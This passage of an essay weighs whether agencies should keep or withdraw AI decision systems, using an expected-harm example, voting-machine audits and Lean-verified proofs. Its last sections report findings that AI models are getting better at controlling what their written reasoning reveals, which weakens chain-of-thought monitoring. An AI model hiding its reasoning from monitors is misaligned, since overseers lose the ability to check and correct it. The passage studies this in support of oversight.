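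If the checks find a share *q* of the remaining faults in each period, the expected harm is 0.1 × 30 × (1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰)/*q*. This equals the benefit of 20 when *q* is about 14 per cent.

The answer changes if the fallback is weak. Suppose the caseworkers have left and the remaining staff make many mistakes, so the system is worth 3 units more than the fallback in each period. The system's total benefit is then 60 units.

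| Share of remaining faults found per period | Expected harm | Net value with a good fallback (benefit 20) | Net value with a weak fallback (benefit 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | About 6 | +14: keep | +54: keep |
| 14 per cent | About 20 | About 0: either | +40: keep |
| 2 per cent | About 50 | −30: withdraw | +10: keep |

With the weak fallback, the agency should keep a system it can barely check. This result is uncomfortable but correct on these numbers, because withdrawing the system would harm people more than keeping it. An agency can therefore rule out withdrawal by neglecting the alternative. The benefit rose from 20 to 60 because the fallback got worse, not because the AI system improved.

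In this calculation, better checks are worth more when the fallback is weak. Suppose the agency could raise the share of faults found from 2 to 50 per cent. With a good fallback, it would otherwise withdraw the system and gain nothing, so the better checks are worth at most 14. With a weak fallback, they are worth up to 44, the difference between 54 and 10. This may help explain why India added a paper record to its machines while Germany, where hand counts produced a result within hours, never bought machines with one.

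Trouble-free use should reassure the agency only if its checks are good at finding faults. Suppose a system starts with a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden fault, and ten periods pass without anyone finding one. That chance falls to about 0.01 per cent if the checks find half of the remaining faults each period, but only to 8.3 per cent if they find 2 per cent. Someone involved in the Dutch controversy told Duenas-Cid that people ask critical questions about a new system but after ten years there is "this sense of complacency". The checks on the Nedap machines were so poor that ten years without a reported problem gave little reason for confidence.

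Sharing one program across many offices does not change the expected harm, but it makes the worst outcome much worse. If 100 offices each used a different program, and each program had a 10 per cent chance of a fault, about ten offices would have a fault, and comparing their results with those of the other ninety might reveal it. With one shared program, there is a 90 per cent chance that no office has a fault and a 10 per cent chance that they all do, in which case there is no working office to compare with. A government that could not cope with a failure everywhere at once should demand more evidence than the expected harm alone would justify.

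In practice, the chance of a hidden fault is usually unknown, and people who disagree about withdrawal will often disagree about it too. Nobody could have said whether it was 1 per cent or 20 per cent for the Irish counting software. The example also adds gains and losses as though they fell on the same people. An agency may save staff time while claimants lose money they need for rent, and equal totals would not make that fair. For a model that might cause a catastrophe, the method is almost useless because it multiplies a tiny guessed probability by an enormous guessed loss.

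### Whether AI can have a paper trail

In the example, better checks help more than any other change the agency could make to the system. For voting machines, the better check was a paper trail, and some AI output already has an equivalent.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read carefully, but it is written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer has usually checked every step of a formal proof against the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics.

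A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code on their own computers and obtained the same file. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. The programs read an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere with the checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one program checked the whole proof in 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. That is a reason to value the many repetitions by other people.

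Nobody has to trust Claude, or know how it found the proof, to accept this result. This is very close to software independence, because an undetected fault in the model can get a false theorem accepted only if the separately written checkers all fail too. Any single checker has a small but real risk of failing. Lean itself has had a bug that could in principle have let through a false proof, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions.

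A more common problem is that a correct proof may prove the wrong statement. Xena, a blog about using Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version, which would reveal the mistake, but it would accept a correct proof of a statement that is true but weaker than intended. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the main result of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have been misled. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof matched it.

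A Lean proof would not meet the German standard of public verifiability. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. Ordinary citizens are even less able to check such a proof. Xena reports that checking an earlier proof of 13 million lines required borrowing a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This is acceptable in mathematics because any expert may repeat the check and the result, unlike that of an election, does not decide who governs.

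Most questions people ask AI have no such test, because nobody can state precisely what would make the answer right. Benefit decisions are a partial exception, because a caseworker can recalculate the payment without the software if the system records the facts, the rule and the calculation. When a system predicts that someone will commit fraud, the caseworker can recalculate only the score.

For such decisions, an agency could borrow from election audits. Caseworkers would decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answers, and a supervisor would examine the disagreements. If 2 per cent of the system's decisions were wrong, a sample of 150 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong decision. The Irish commission had wanted similar parallel tests for voting, according to a summary in The Irish Times. Such tests are easier for benefit claims than for secret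 ballots because the agency can see the claims. They depend on caseworkers recognising the right answer, so they work better for eligibility decisions than for predictions.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, need a different kind of record. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, output and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing so, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as developers change their models.

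Written reasoning is also a poor substitute for a paper trail because the model produces it. The German court rejected printouts of stored votes for a similar reason. A log kept by the computer system around the agent is more independent, because it can record which files the agent opened and which messages it sent, whatever the agent wrote about its plans. But it does not record the purpose of an action, so a harmful step may look like ordinary work.

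These records are becoming less reliable. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, examined how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that tests of new models also suggested such a trend. Models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what the written reasoning reveals. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some changes came faster than AISI had expected. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

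People can now accept a model's work without trusting the model if a computer can check the answer, but when they have to watch the model itself, the evidence is getting weaker as models get stronger. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that greater ability must not come at the expense of scrutiny. On the numbers in the invented example, an agency with a good fallback should withdraw its system once the checks find fewer than about one in seven faults per period, even if the system has become more useful and nobody has found anything wrong with it.
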